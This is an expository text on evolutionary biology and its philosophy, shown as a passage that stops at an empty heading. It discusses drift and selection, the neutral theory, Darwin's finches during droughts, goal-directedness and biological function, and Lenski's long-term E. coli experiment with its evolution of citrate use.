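Biologists would say that drift eliminated the 98 helpful mutations, but philosophers disagree about what this means. In a 1984 paper, John Beatty described selection and drift as two kinds of sampling. In selection, differences between organisms affect which of them reproduce, while in drift they don't.

Beatty then described a case that is hard to classify. A forest has more dark trees than light ones, and dark moths are better hidden than light moths on the dark trees. One year, the dark moths happen to land mostly on light trees, and birds eat more of them than of the light moths. Colour affected which moths the birds caught, which suggests selection, but the type better suited to the forest did worse through bad luck, which suggests drift. Beatty concluded that drift is difficult to separate from the improbable results of selection.

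Roberta Millstein replied in 2002 that the difficulty comes from defining selection and drift by their outcomes. If they are processes, the moths underwent selection because birds caught them according to colour, even though the result was unlikely. Robert Brandon objected in 2005 that there is only one process, in which organisms with different chances of reproducing either reproduce or don't. On his view, selection accounts for the expected result and drift is any departure from it. Population geneticists use the word "drift" this way when they attribute the loss of a helpful mutation to it, even though the mutation affects its carriers' chances of reproducing.

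In 2002, Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew argued in one paper, and Mohan Matthen and Ariew in another, that the real causes are events in the lives of individual organisms, such as a bird eating a moth. On their view, "selection" and "drift" describe statistical features of many such events and are not themselves causes. If ten tosses of a fair coin produce seven heads, each toss has its own physical causes, and chance is not an additional force that produced the two extra heads.

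Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber argued in 2005 that if changing one thing reliably changes another, the first is a cause of the second. Experimenters can change how much populations drift by changing their size. In 1957, Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky reported starting some fly populations with 20 founders and others with 4,000. The populations with 20 founders later differed more from one another than those with 4,000 did.

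Walsh replied that the amount of drift depends on how one divides the organisms into populations. For example, Buri's populations, considered separately, would typically change by 8.8 percentage points in the first generation. Considered as a single population of 1,680 flies, they would typically change by less than 1 point, although the births and deaths are the same. A defender of the causal view can answer that the division was not arbitrary, because flies in different populations could not mate with each other. Millstein has defended a view of this kind, in which populations are real groups whose members interact in surviving and reproducing.

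The experiment with founders is good evidence that population size affects how much outcomes vary. It does not show that drift is a separate process from selection, because Brandon's single process would produce the same result. The dispute does not change the mathematics, and all sides can accept that a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage usually disappears.

### Kimura's neutral theory

A mutation can also become fixed by chance. In 1968 Kimura proposed that most of the changes that become fixed in DNA and proteins are neutral and spread by drift. According to this neutral theory of molecular evolution, helpful mutations are too rare to account for much of the molecular difference between species. The theory doesn't require most mutations to be neutral, since many are harmful and selection removes them. It is also compatible with eyes and wings being adaptations.

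The neutral theory predicts that the rate of neutral change does not depend on population size. If each gene copy undergoes neutral mutations at rate μ per generation, a population of N diploid individuals produces 2Nμ of them each generation. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation, so neutral changes become fixed at the rate 2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ. Large populations produce more neutral mutations, but each is less likely to become fixed, and the two effects cancel exactly. If μ stays constant, neutral differences between species accumulate steadily and can serve as a "molecular clock".

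Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) call this one of the most elegant and widely applied results in population genetics. They say it works well for mutations that are neutral in every environment and alongside any other genes. But a mutation that is neutral only alongside certain genes may change the effects of later mutations, and so contribute to adaptation.

If a fraction b of all mutations are helpful, helpful mutations arise at a rate of 2Nbμ. Each has a probability of about 2s of becoming fixed, so they become fixed at a rate of about 4Nsbμ. In a population of a million with s = 0.01 and b = 0.01, that is 400μ, or 400 times the rate expected if every mutation were neutral. The true figure would be lower because so many spreading mutations would compete with one another, but helpful mutations would still greatly outnumber neutral ones among those that became fixed.

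### Helpful mutations that run out of time

A group led by Jianzhi Zhang at the University of Michigan argues that helpful mutations are this common. *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed experiments in which researchers had made many mutations in particular genes of yeast and *E. coli* and compared the mutants' growth with that of the normal type. More than 1 per cent of the mutations were beneficial, according to SciTechDaily's *Evolution Is Not Neutral* (2025), a reprint of the university's announcement. At that rate, if conditions stayed constant, more than 99 per cent of fixed mutations would be beneficial, and genes would evolve much faster than they do.

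They attribute this to changing conditions. "Antagonistic pleiotropy" here means that a mutation is helpful in one environment and harmful in another. A mutation may start to spread but become harmful before it reaches fixation. To test this, the group grew yeast for 800 generations, keeping some populations in one growth medium and moving others through ten media for 80 generations each. The populations in changing media had far fewer beneficial mutations.

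Eighty generations may be too few. Suppose a mutation begins in one cell in a million and its ratio to other cells grows by 10 per cent per generation. If it escapes early loss, it needs about 145 generations to reach half the population. After 80, it is in only about 0.2 per cent of cells.

The explanation would also account for an older puzzle. Chen and Zhang (2020) note in *Antagonistic pleiotropy conceals molecular adaptations in changing environments* that in laboratory populations under constant conditions, DNA changes that alter a protein usually accumulate faster than changes that don't. Comparisons between the genomes of natural populations almost always show the reverse. In the group's later simulations, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers reveal a groundbreaking new theory of evolution*, most long-term changes in shifting environments behaved as if neutral and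 accumulated at a steady rate, as the molecular clock requires.

Much of Kimura's description of the results still holds under the model. Zhang says that "the outcome was neutral, but the process was not neutral". He disagrees with Kimura about why so few helpful mutations become fixed. Kimura argued that they seldom arise, while Zhang argues that they arise often but stop being helpful. The model also differs from an earlier one in which the effects of a changing environment nearly cancel out over time. Song and colleagues explain in their paper's supplement that, in their model, a temporarily helpful mutation is harmful on average over many generations.

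The yeast experiment supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that natural environments change at the right speed or in the right way to produce the observed rates. Studies of wild finches help to show how often conditions reverse in nature. The estimate of 1 per cent also depends on accurate measurements. If just 1 in 100 unhelpful mutations were mistakenly measured as helpful, those errors alone would produce an estimate of about 1 per cent. Zhang adds that the data come from single-celled organisms and may not apply to animals or plants.

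Evidence of adaptation from genome comparisons is also contested. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution* that selection against harmful mutations has confounded the usual signs of selection for helpful ones.

### A bias among equally fit types

Even when all types are equally fit, some outcomes of drift are more likely than others. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simulations with biomorphs, branching figures designed by Dawkins. In one simulation, a population of 2,000 evolved without selection, and the researchers followed three figures that differed in how many sets of genes could produce them. The figure that the most sets could produce appeared most often, and the one that the fewest could produce appeared only twice.

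A 2026 paper by Razi Fachareldeen and Naama Brenner of the Technion in Israel describes another bias, which does depend on selection. The university announced the paper on 26 August, according to Xinhua's *Study finds evolution favors paths that protect against future change* (2026). The model concerns a "fitness plateau", a range of types that are all equally fit. Nield's *Evolution Might Not Be as Random as We Thought, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that in the mathematical model and in simulations of hundreds of generations, populations moved steadily towards the flatter regions of the plateau, where small mutations do less harm. Biologists usually expect a population to wander across such a plateau at random.

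The reason is that a population always includes some mutants. For example, types A and B may each produce 100 offspring, 10 of them with a new mutation. If A is in a steep region, all 10 of its mutants may die, whereas B, in a flat region, loses only 2. A then has 90 surviving offspring and B has 98. If this continues for ten generations, the ratio of B's descendants to A's grows to about 2.3 times its starting value.

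Biologists had already described a related effect, "survival of the flattest". *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (2025) summarises it as the tendency of populations with high mutation rates to settle on lower but flatter fitness peaks rather than higher but sharper ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a version in which both mutation and the fitness peak follow bell curves. If mutation adds a variance of 1 to a single trait each generation, a population on a narrow peak with a squared width of 2 settles at an average fitness of 71 per cent of the maximum, while one on a broad peak with a squared width of 20 settles at 89 per cent. A broad peak with a maximum of 8 offspring therefore gives an average of 7.16, slightly more than the 7.07 from a narrow peak with a maximum of 10. In the Technion model, the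 maximum is the same everywhere.

Small populations may become robust in a different way. Selection in these populations can be too weak to remove slightly harmful mutations. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2017) presents models and experiments with digital organisms which suggest that small populations end up with genomes in which such mutations are less likely.

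Nield calls the movement in the Technion model "directional drift", but the researchers describe it as deterministic. It occurs because some types reliably lose fewer descendants than others, so it is not drift in the sense of a change due to chance. Technion's *The Flat Side of Evolution* states that robustness can emerge without direct selection for it. Whether this process counts as selection depends on how many generations the measure of fitness covers. A and B are equally fit if we count offspring at birth, but B is fitter if we count grandchildren. Types in flat regions spread because fewer of their mutants die now. Any protection against future change is a by-product, so Xinhua's headline, which refers to such protection, could also give the wrong impression.

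The result comes from a simplified model, and the researchers have not yet extended it to more complex organisms and ecosystems. It would matter most where mutation is frequent and the population is large. If mutants in the example made up 1 in 10,000 offspring instead of 1 in 10, B's advantage over A would be less than 0.01 per cent per generation, and in a small population drift would hide it.

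## Finch beaks in a drought and whether selection has a goal

Zhang's explanation for why so few helpful mutations become fixed depends on natural conditions changing often enough to reverse selection. One of the longest records of such reversals comes from Daphne Major, an uninhabited Galápagos island of about a third of a square kilometre. The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant began ringing and measuring finches there in 1973. They and their colleagues found nearly every nest, so they could follow individual birds and their offspring from year to year.

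### The drought of 1977

The medium ground finch (*Geospiza fortis*) weighs about 18 grams and eats mostly seeds in the dry season. Almost no rain fell on the island between March 1976 and January 1978. The finches ate the small seeds first, and most of what remained was large and hard. *Tribulus* seeds have a woody case that only a finch with a large beak, deep from top to bottom, can crack. Grant (1992), in *Systematics and micro-evolution*, reports that 97 of 640 ringed birds (15 per cent) survived.

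Stratton (2008), in *The Evolution of Phenotypes*, a draft textbook chapter, gives counts by beak depth for a slightly different sample. Grouped into three classes, they are:

| Beak depth | Birds before the drought | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9 mm | 241 | 13 | 5% |
| 9–9.9 mm | 294 | 25 | 9% |
| 10 mm or more | 216 | 52 | 24% |

If beak depth had made no difference to survival, a gap as wide as the one between survival rates of 5 and 24 per cent would almost never occur in samples of this size. Luck still mattered a great deal to individual birds, since three-quarters of those with the deepest beaks died and a few with shallow beaks lived.

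According to the Open University's *Natural selection in Darwin's finches*, the genetic differences behind beak size were already present in the population, and the drought changed how common they were. It did not cause mutations for deep beaks.

### Predicting the next generation

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, predicts how much of the survivors' advantage in beak depth will appear in their offspring. According to Stratton, the average depth was 9.31 mm before the drought and 9.84 mm among the survivors that bred, so the selection differential S was 0.53 mm. With a heritability h² of 0.78, the predicted response R is 0.78 × 0.53 = 0.41 mm, which gives an average of 9.72 mm in the next generation. The birds that hatched in 1978 averaged 9.70 mm.

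The match is slightly less exact with the Open University's figures for the three averages, 9.2, 9.9 and 9.7 mm, from which the equation predicts 9.75 mm. In both sets of figures, roughly three-quarters of the change among the survivors passed to their offspring.

Peter Boag, a graduate student on the project, had estimated heritability by comparing fully grown offspring with the average of their two parents. But relatives can also resemble one another for reasons other than genes. A well-fed mother, for instance, may lay large eggs that produce large chicks. One check is to compare offspring with each parent separately and double the result, because one parent supplies only half the genes. Stratton's figures give a heritability of 0.78 from mothers but only 0.44 from fathers. DNA tests showed that 44 of 223 chicks were not the offspring of the male at the nest. Leaving out males that were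 not the true fathers raised the estimate from fathers to 0.72. Fathers do not lay eggs, so the similar estimates from mothers and fathers suggest that the resemblance is mostly genetic, although fathers also feed the chicks.

Finches with deep beaks usually also have wide beaks and heavy bodies. Grant describes a statistical analysis that separated the effect of each trait on survival from the effects of the others. In 1976–77 selection favored heavier bodies, deeper beaks and narrower beaks. The survivors' beaks were still wider on average than those of the original population, because the advantage of depth outweighed the disadvantage of width. A trait can therefore change in one direction even when selection on it favors the other.

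### Another dry spell with the opposite result

In 1982–83 a severe El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, brought exceptional rain. Gibbs and Grant (1987), in *Ecological Consequences of an Exceptionally Strong El Nino Event on Darwin's Finches*, recorded 1,359 mm, ten times the previous wet-season maximum. Small seeds rose from 20 per cent of total seed weight to more than 80 per cent. Grant and Grant (2004), in *Evolution of Darwin's finches*, report that the rain lasted eight months and vines smothered both the *Tribulus* plants and the cactuses.

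The birds bred prolifically during the rains, and selection came later, in a dry period from mid-1984 to the end of 1985. This time smaller birds survived better. Grant's figures for three periods of high mortality show the reversal. The last column gives the difference in average beak depth between the survivors and the original population, in standard deviations:

| Period | Birds measured | Survival | Difference in beak depth |
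|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–77 | 640 | 15% | +0.60 |
| 1981–82 | 197 | 65% | +0.12 |
| 1984–85 | 496 | 36% | −0.18 |

The first episode raised the average beak depth of the next generation by about 4 per cent, and the last lowered it by 2 to 3 per cent. Grant cautions that observations like these can only suggest why some birds survived, and that establishing the cause requires experiments. But the reversal strengthens the explanation based on seeds, because both periods were dry and differed mainly in the food available.

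Competitors can also change which beaks are best. *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2006) reports that the medium ground finch's beak size diverged from that of the large ground finch 22 years after the larger species arrived on the island. This happened when the two species had together severely depleted the food supply.

### Thirty years without a destination

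Grant and Grant, in *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, place these episodes in a record from 1972 to 2001. Selection affected body size about once every three years. In the medium ground finch, it favored larger and smaller size equally often. Evolution was predictable from one generation to the next. In ten comparisons of changes in beak size and shape, the predicted and observed responses had a correlation of 0.83. But nobody in 1973 could have predicted what the birds would look like in 2001, because the weather and its effects on the plants were unpredictable.

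Despite the reversals, the birds ended up different from how they had started. The medium ground finch's beak became more pointed in the mid-1980s and stayed that way for the next 15 years. If the Grants had measured the birds only at the beginning and end, they would have missed the rise and fall in beak size in between.

The other resident species, the cactus finch, changed against the direction of selection. Selection repeatedly favored larger bodies and never favored smaller beaks, yet the birds gradually became smaller and their beaks blunter. The Grants attribute much of this to occasional breeding with medium ground finches, which are smaller. In the Price equation, selection pushed average size up, but the transmission effect pulled it down because the offspring of mixed pairs were smaller than their cactus finch parents.

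Grant calculated how far selection could go if it kept pushing one way. Species of ground finch that live together differ by at least 15 per cent in some dimension of the beak, and four episodes of selection as strong as the one in 1977 could produce that difference in beak depth. When he included several traits, he found that turning the medium ground finch into the large ground finch would take about 20 episodes, or 2,000 years at one episode per century. The calculation shows that the observed selection is strong enough to produce new species quickly, but not that it was leading to one, since its direction on Daphne Major reversed within eight years.

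The seeds that remained thus set the direction of selection in each episode, but over the whole period selection had no target like the finished sentence stored in Dawkins's program.

### A gene that spreads while harming its carriers

Selection depends on which organisms survive and reproduce now, whatever happens later. The large beaks that helped finches survive in 1977 had become a handicap by 1985. A gene can also spread even though it harms its carriers and would destroy the population if it took over.

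In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) gives an example from the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. A male's X-bearing sperm produce daughters and his Y-bearing sperm produce sons. Some males have a variant of the X chromosome whose genes prevent Y-bearing sperm from developing. These males make far fewer viable sperm than normal. Biologists use the term "segregation distorter" for a gene that gets into more than the expected half of the working sperm or eggs.

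In an invented example, an ordinary male fathers 100 offspring, and the 50 daughters each inherit his X. A male with the distorting X fathers 20 per cent fewer offspring, but all 80 are daughters, so he passes on his X 80 times instead of 50. His daughters pass the variant to half their offspring, which is the normal rate, so it has an advantage only in males, which carry about a third of all X chromosomes. If it does no harm to females, it becomes about 18 per cent more common each generation while it is rare.

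The variant keeps its advantage over the ordinary X even when males become scarce. If it reached fixation, no male would father a son, and the population would die out in the next generation for lack of males, even though selection had favored the variant at every step. The variant chromosome has higher fitness than its competitor, measured in expected copies, but the male fly carrying it has lower fitness.

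Such takeovers seem to be uncommon. Genes on the other chromosomes are passed on less when the male has fewer offspring, so a mutation there that blocks the distorter can spread. Okasha notes that organisms have evolved mechanisms that suppress most such conflicts. These mechanisms also evolve because they help the genes responsible for them spread, not because they will save the species.

### Goal-directed organisms and an undirected process

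Many biologists hold that organisms have goals but that evolution does not. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" for goal-directedness in living things, to distinguish it from older ideas of purpose in nature, such as the belief that evolution follows a plan.

Ernst Mayr developed the most influential version. He called a process teleonomic if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint, as when a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched. The program exists in the salmon before the journey begins, so the destination does not have to cause anything backwards in time. Mayr used "goal" to mean a represented target, which need not be conscious. Evolution has no goal in this sense because no program guides it.

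Critics object that the "program" is only a metaphor. Which genes are active depends on conditions inside and outside the cell, so the genome does not work like a fixed list of instructions. Okasha accepts this criticism but thinks part of Mayr's view may survive. A process could count as goal-directed if some inner state represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. This describes some animal behaviour well, but it is less clear that it describes a tadpole turning into a frog, because the tadpole's genome would have to represent the frog.

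The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by what a system does. On his account, a goal-directed system can reach its endpoint from different starting points and corrects itself after disturbances, as the human body does in keeping the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. He had to add a condition to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. His account also has trouble with goals that can't be reached, since a salmon still seems to be heading for its stream even if the stream has dried up.

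Behaviour can also suggest a goal that isn't there. *Portia* spiders seem to plan their routes when they take detours around obstacles to reach prey, even losing sight of it on the way, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines in view. Okasha therefore considers whether the processes people call goal-directed have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim. He thinks goal-directedness is an objective property only if these processes share something internal, such as a representation of the endpoint.

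### McShea's field theory

The biologist Daniel McShea argued in 2023 that most large-scale evolutionary trends would count as goal-directed, with no mind or intention involved. By "goal-directed" he means that a system returns to its course after a disturbance and, following Nagel, that it can find that course from many starting points. In his field theory, systems behave this way because something larger surrounds and guides them. For example, a sea turtle carried off course by a current can still find its home beach because the earth's magnetic field is present wherever it goes.

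For an evolving population, the surrounding "field" is its ecology. McShea's example is the white-throated rail, a bird that flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra and lost the ability to fly, probably because the island had no predators. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, the same species recolonised it and became flightless again. McShea does not claim that such results are inevitable, since a goal-directed process can fail.

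Under field theory, the changes recorded in the finches over thirty years do not count as goal-directed. McShea requires a field to stay stable for much longer than the population takes to respond, but the seed supply on Daphne Major changed within a few years. If a trend results from a series of unrelated causes, such as food shortage one year and predators the next, he classes it as chance, so he and the Grants could agree about the finches. His claim concerns trends over millions of years, such as increases in body size, and applies only if such trends occurred and selection or another physical cause guided them.

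Surprisingly, McShea's theory may count one trend as goal-directed but not another with exactly the same shape. Suppose a group of animals starts out close to the smallest size at which its members can survive. As the group produces new species, its average size will rise even if large animals have no advantage, because much smaller ones cannot survive. McShea counts this trend as goal-directed because selection maintains the lower limit. But he does not count a rise in diversity that occurs only because diversity cannot fall below zero, since that limit is mathematical.

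The most serious objection to field theory is that it is too permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) cites a 2025 critique by García-Valdecasa that makes this objection. Under the theory, even the marble in the bowl is goal-directed. McShea accepts this but says goal-directedness comes in degrees, with the marble near the bottom of the scale and human intentions far above it. He also accepts that his account of selection restates natural selection, but thinks the new wording is useful because it reveals a structure that evolution shares with turtles and torpedoes.

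This reply makes the theory consistent but weakens its claim. Calling a trend goal-directed in McShea's sense means little more than that a lasting cause guided it and would guide it again after a disturbance. Supporters of teleonomy can accept that and still deny that evolution has a goal in Mayr's sense.

### Organisms as agents

Some researchers literally attribute purpose to whole organisms. Okasha cites Anthony Trewavas, who argues that plants are intelligent, and Dennis Bray, who says single cells have knowledge of their surroundings. Both base this on how these organisms adjust their behaviour to their circumstances. "Goal" here means something close to intention. Okasha's main reservation is that much of this flexibility has narrow limits, and that experiments can often make apparently clever behaviour look mechanical.

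The claim is easier to defend for some animals. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test in which a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while the behaviour of one that stops depends on whether it still wants the result. Dickinson also requires the animal to learn that a different action now produces the reward, and he argues that rats meet both conditions.

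Evolutionary biologists more often treat organisms as agents without meaning it literally. They may say that a worker honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers because she wants the queen's offspring to be reared instead, though her behavior can be explained without any such wish. Critics can object that such language adds nothing to saying that egg-eating has a function, and that it can lead people to confuse the evolutionary explanation with what goes on in the bee's nervous system.

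Okasha answers that traits have functions, but only a whole organism can have a goal. Speaking of an organism's goal assumes that its traits all contribute to the same end, its survival and reproduction. He calls this "unity of purpose". It is an empirical assumption that is usually close to the truth but can be false. The fly with the distorting X has one trait that works against the rest. So does an ant infected with a certain liver fluke, which climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The parasite needs this to complete its life cycle.

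Even if organisms have goals, it doesn't follow that evolution does. A finch struggling with a *Tribulus* seed may well want to open it, but no finch was trying to give the next generation deeper beaks.

### How a heart can be for pumping without a designer

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function. Before Darwin, people usually explained this by saying that a creator had designed the heart to pump. Many philosophers now explain it through natural selection. On this view, a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect that led selection to preserve the trait. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than those whose hearts pumped badly, so their descendants have hearts because of the pumping and not the sound.

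The idea builds on philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 definition of function. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. An animal has a heart because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so the definition doesn't require a heart to pump before it exists. The definition also separates functions from lucky uses, such as holding up glasses, which is not why people have noses.

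Wright's definition is too broad. If a rockfall remains on a road because it keeps out the machines that would clear it, then by his definition its function is to block the road. Limiting the definition to effects that natural selection has favored excludes this case, because rockfalls do not have ancestors that left more offspring by blocking roads.

Another objection is that people knew what hearts were for long before they knew about natural selection. William Harvey described the heart's function in 1616. In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, regardless of the part's history. A defender of selected effects can reply that Harvey did not need to know what makes pumping a function to recognise it as one, just as people could identify gold before anyone knew about atoms.

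The two accounts differ most clearly over defects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins's account implies that a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood lacks the function of circulating blood. On the selected-effects view, the heart has that function but fails to perform it, which is closer to what doctors mean by malfunction. Cummins's account better describes how physiologists work out what an organ does, since they rarely need its evolutionary history. The selected-effects account explains why the heart exists, while Cummins's explains how the body works.

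A selected effect is not a goal in any of the three senses, because it depends only on what happened in the past. The finches that hatched in 1978 had deeper beaks because their parents could crack hard seeds, so on this view cracking hard seeds was a function of the extra depth. By the same standard, destroying Y-bearing sperm is the function of the distorter's genes, even though it harms every male fly that carries them.

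## Twelve bacterial populations and how repeatable evolution is

The finches of Daphne Major have had only one history, so nobody can check whether the same beaks would evolve if the years since 1973 happened again. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked this question about all life in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding life's history like a tape to the distant past and letting it run again. He expected a very different result and doubted that anything like human beings would evolve a second time.

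Gould's main example was the Burgess Shale, a set of animal fossils about 500 million years old. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) explains that these animals had a far wider range of body plans than living animals do. Gould argued that if different animals had survived, their descendants would have looked nothing like the animals we know. He called this dependence on the details of the past "contingency."

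The philosopher John Beatty pointed out that Gould described the replay in two ways, sometimes starting from exactly the same conditions and sometimes from slightly different ones. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, treat both as aspects of one idea, that an outcome depends on a history that did not have to happen. Even if two runs start out identical, they will soon differ in detail because chance affects which mutations arise and which disappear. Biologists disagree about how much these details affect the eventual outcome.

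Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist who had worked on the same fossils, thought chance events mattered little. He pointed to convergence, in which lineages independently evolve similar features, and concluded that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". One example in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) is the flagellar motor, which some microbes use to swim. It evolved separately in bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

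Evolution in nature has repeated itself in some cases and not in others. *Anolis* lizards evolved much the same set of body types separately on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, each type suited to a particular way of life. Day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean also evolved several types, but not the same ones as *Anolis*. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but with different anatomy.

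Such comparisons have two weaknesses. Natural environments are never exactly alike, so different outcomes may be due to different conditions. Similar outcomes may mean either that the environment has only one good solution or that related lineages inherited the same few options. Blount argues that the second explanation would support Gould's view, because history would have narrowed the choices.

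### Lenski's long-term experiment

In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida experiment, started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. They were genetically identical except for a harmless marker that distinguished six from the other six.

Every day, the researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh broth. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before they run out of glucose. At first, each population reached about 500 million cells a day. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so all the variation comes from new mutations. Every 500 generations, or about 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so researchers can compare them with their descendants or restart evolution from any sample. The populations had passed 73,000 generations by 2020 (Maddamsetti and Grant, *Divergent Evolution of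 Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, 2020).

All twelve populations evolved higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. The researchers measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in competition with the ancestor. Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which fitness had not reached a maximum after 50,000 generations.

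The populations also acquired mutations in many of the same genes. At least three genes mutated in all twelve populations, although most of the genes researchers examined had no mutations in any of them. Chance alone would almost never produce this. If each population had 50 mutations spread at random over 4,000 genes, the chance that a given gene had a mutation in all twelve would be less than 1 in 10²².

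The exact changes within these genes usually differed between populations. This suggests that selection caused most of the repetition, because if certain letters of DNA were just prone to mutate, the same letters should have changed each time. Mutation bias probably contributed in at least one case, since all twelve populations lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose through similar deletions involving the same mobile piece of DNA.

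The populations also diverged. Six evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original rate. Within 10,000 generations, ten acquired mutations in at least one of three genes that affect how DNA coils. One of the other two has no such mutation, despite its high mutation rate. Maddamsetti and Grant suggest that these mutations could spread only during a limited period early in the experiment.

### The population that began to feed on citrate

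The largest difference involved citrate, which is in the broth to bind metals. Citrate is also a potential food, with about twelve molecules for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* can ferment citrate without oxygen but normally cannot feed on it when oxygen is present, as it is in Lenski's flasks. The bacterium has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present.

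In one population, about 0.5 per cent of cells could use citrate by generation 31,500. Their share rose to 19 per cent over the next 1,000 generations and then fell to about 1 per cent. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) attributes the fall to competition from cells that could not use citrate but had acquired another helpful mutation. Soon after generation 33,000, better citrate users took over. The population grew several times larger, and the broth became visibly cloudier. The researchers ruled out contamination because the citrate users had mutations found only in that population.

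None of the other populations had evolved the ability to use citrate after 65,000 generations. Each population had produced billions of mutations in its first 30,000 generations, but the genome has only about 14 million possible single-letter changes. An ordinary mutation would therefore have occurred many times in every population. Either citrate use required an extraordinarily rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it required other mutations first.

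### Restarting evolution from frozen ancestors

Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by restarting evolution from bacteria frozen at different times. If the trait needed only one rare mutation, it should be equally likely to evolve from early and late samples. If it depended on earlier mutations, it should evolve more often from late ones.

In the first of three experiments, the researchers grew the bacteria under the original conditions. In the other two, they spread them on plates where citrate was the only food:

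| Method | Cultures | Citrate-using mutants | Earliest generation that produced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 |
| Citrate plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 |
| Citrate plates, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 |

All 17 mutants came from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The result of the largest experiment was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.08), but the combined result of all three was (p < 0.0001). If early and late samples had been equally likely to evolve the trait, chance would produce a combined pattern at least this strong less than once in 10,000 times.

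The researchers found no mutants able to use citrate among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, so they could only put an upper limit on the ancestor's rate of mutation to citrate use, at 3.6 per 10 trillion cells per generation. They estimated a rate of 6.6 per 10 trillion in a set of later bacteria, but from only two mutants in 280 cultures, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The later bacteria did not mutate more in general. Their rate of mutation to using the sugar arabinose, an unrelated trait, was almost identical to the ancestor's.

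### Potentiation, actualisation and refinement

In 2012 the researchers sequenced the genomes of 29 bacteria from this population. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, divided the evolution of citrate use into three stages:

1. **Potentiation:** Earlier mutations made the trait possible or easier to evolve.
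2. **Actualisation:** A further mutation produced a weak form of the trait.
3. **Refinement:** Later mutations made it effective.

The actualising mutation duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that included *citT*. This placed one copy of the gene next to a promoter, a sequence that turns on genes. The promoter normally belongs to another gene and works when oxygen is present. When the researchers inserted this arrangement into a bacterium that could not use citrate, the bacterium gained a very weak ability to do so. Thirteen descendants of a citrate user had lost the ability, and all of them had also lost the duplication.

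Refinement began with extra copies of the new arrangement. Early citrate users had varying numbers of copies, and one had nine in a row. To test whether more copies would help, the researchers put the arrangement on a plasmid present in many copies per cell. The bacteria then grew about as well on citrate as a strain from generation 33,000.

The same plasmid provided evidence of potentiation. It worked well in a bacterium from the lineage in which citrate use had evolved, but poorly in the ancestor and in members of two other lineages from the same population. The effect of the arrangement therefore depended on mutations already present, a dependence geneticists call epistasis. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that epistasis matters to Gould's argument because, if every mutation had the same effect regardless of the others, later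 changes would not meaningfully depend on earlier ones.

Citrate use evolved through different mutations in different replays. All 19 re-evolved mutants that the researchers examined had changes affecting the same gene, *citT*, but only eight had duplications like the original, and no two of those duplications had the same boundaries. In six other mutants, a mobile piece of DNA had inserted next to the gene.

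Competition also delayed citrate use. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) investigated why it evolved so late and only once. According to the 2018 review by Blount and colleagues, Leon's team found that the ability would have been slightly beneficial even in the ancestor, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were much more beneficial at the time. For example, if citrate users increased by 1 per cent per generation relative to the ancestor and a glucose mutant increased by 10 per cent, the ratio of citrate users to glucose mutants would fall about 5,000-fold in 100 generations.

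Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful, and further mutations made it slightly beneficial again. By then, highly beneficial mutations were no longer sweeping through the population, so bacteria that used citrate weakly could survive long enough to improve.

### The same trait within 100 generations

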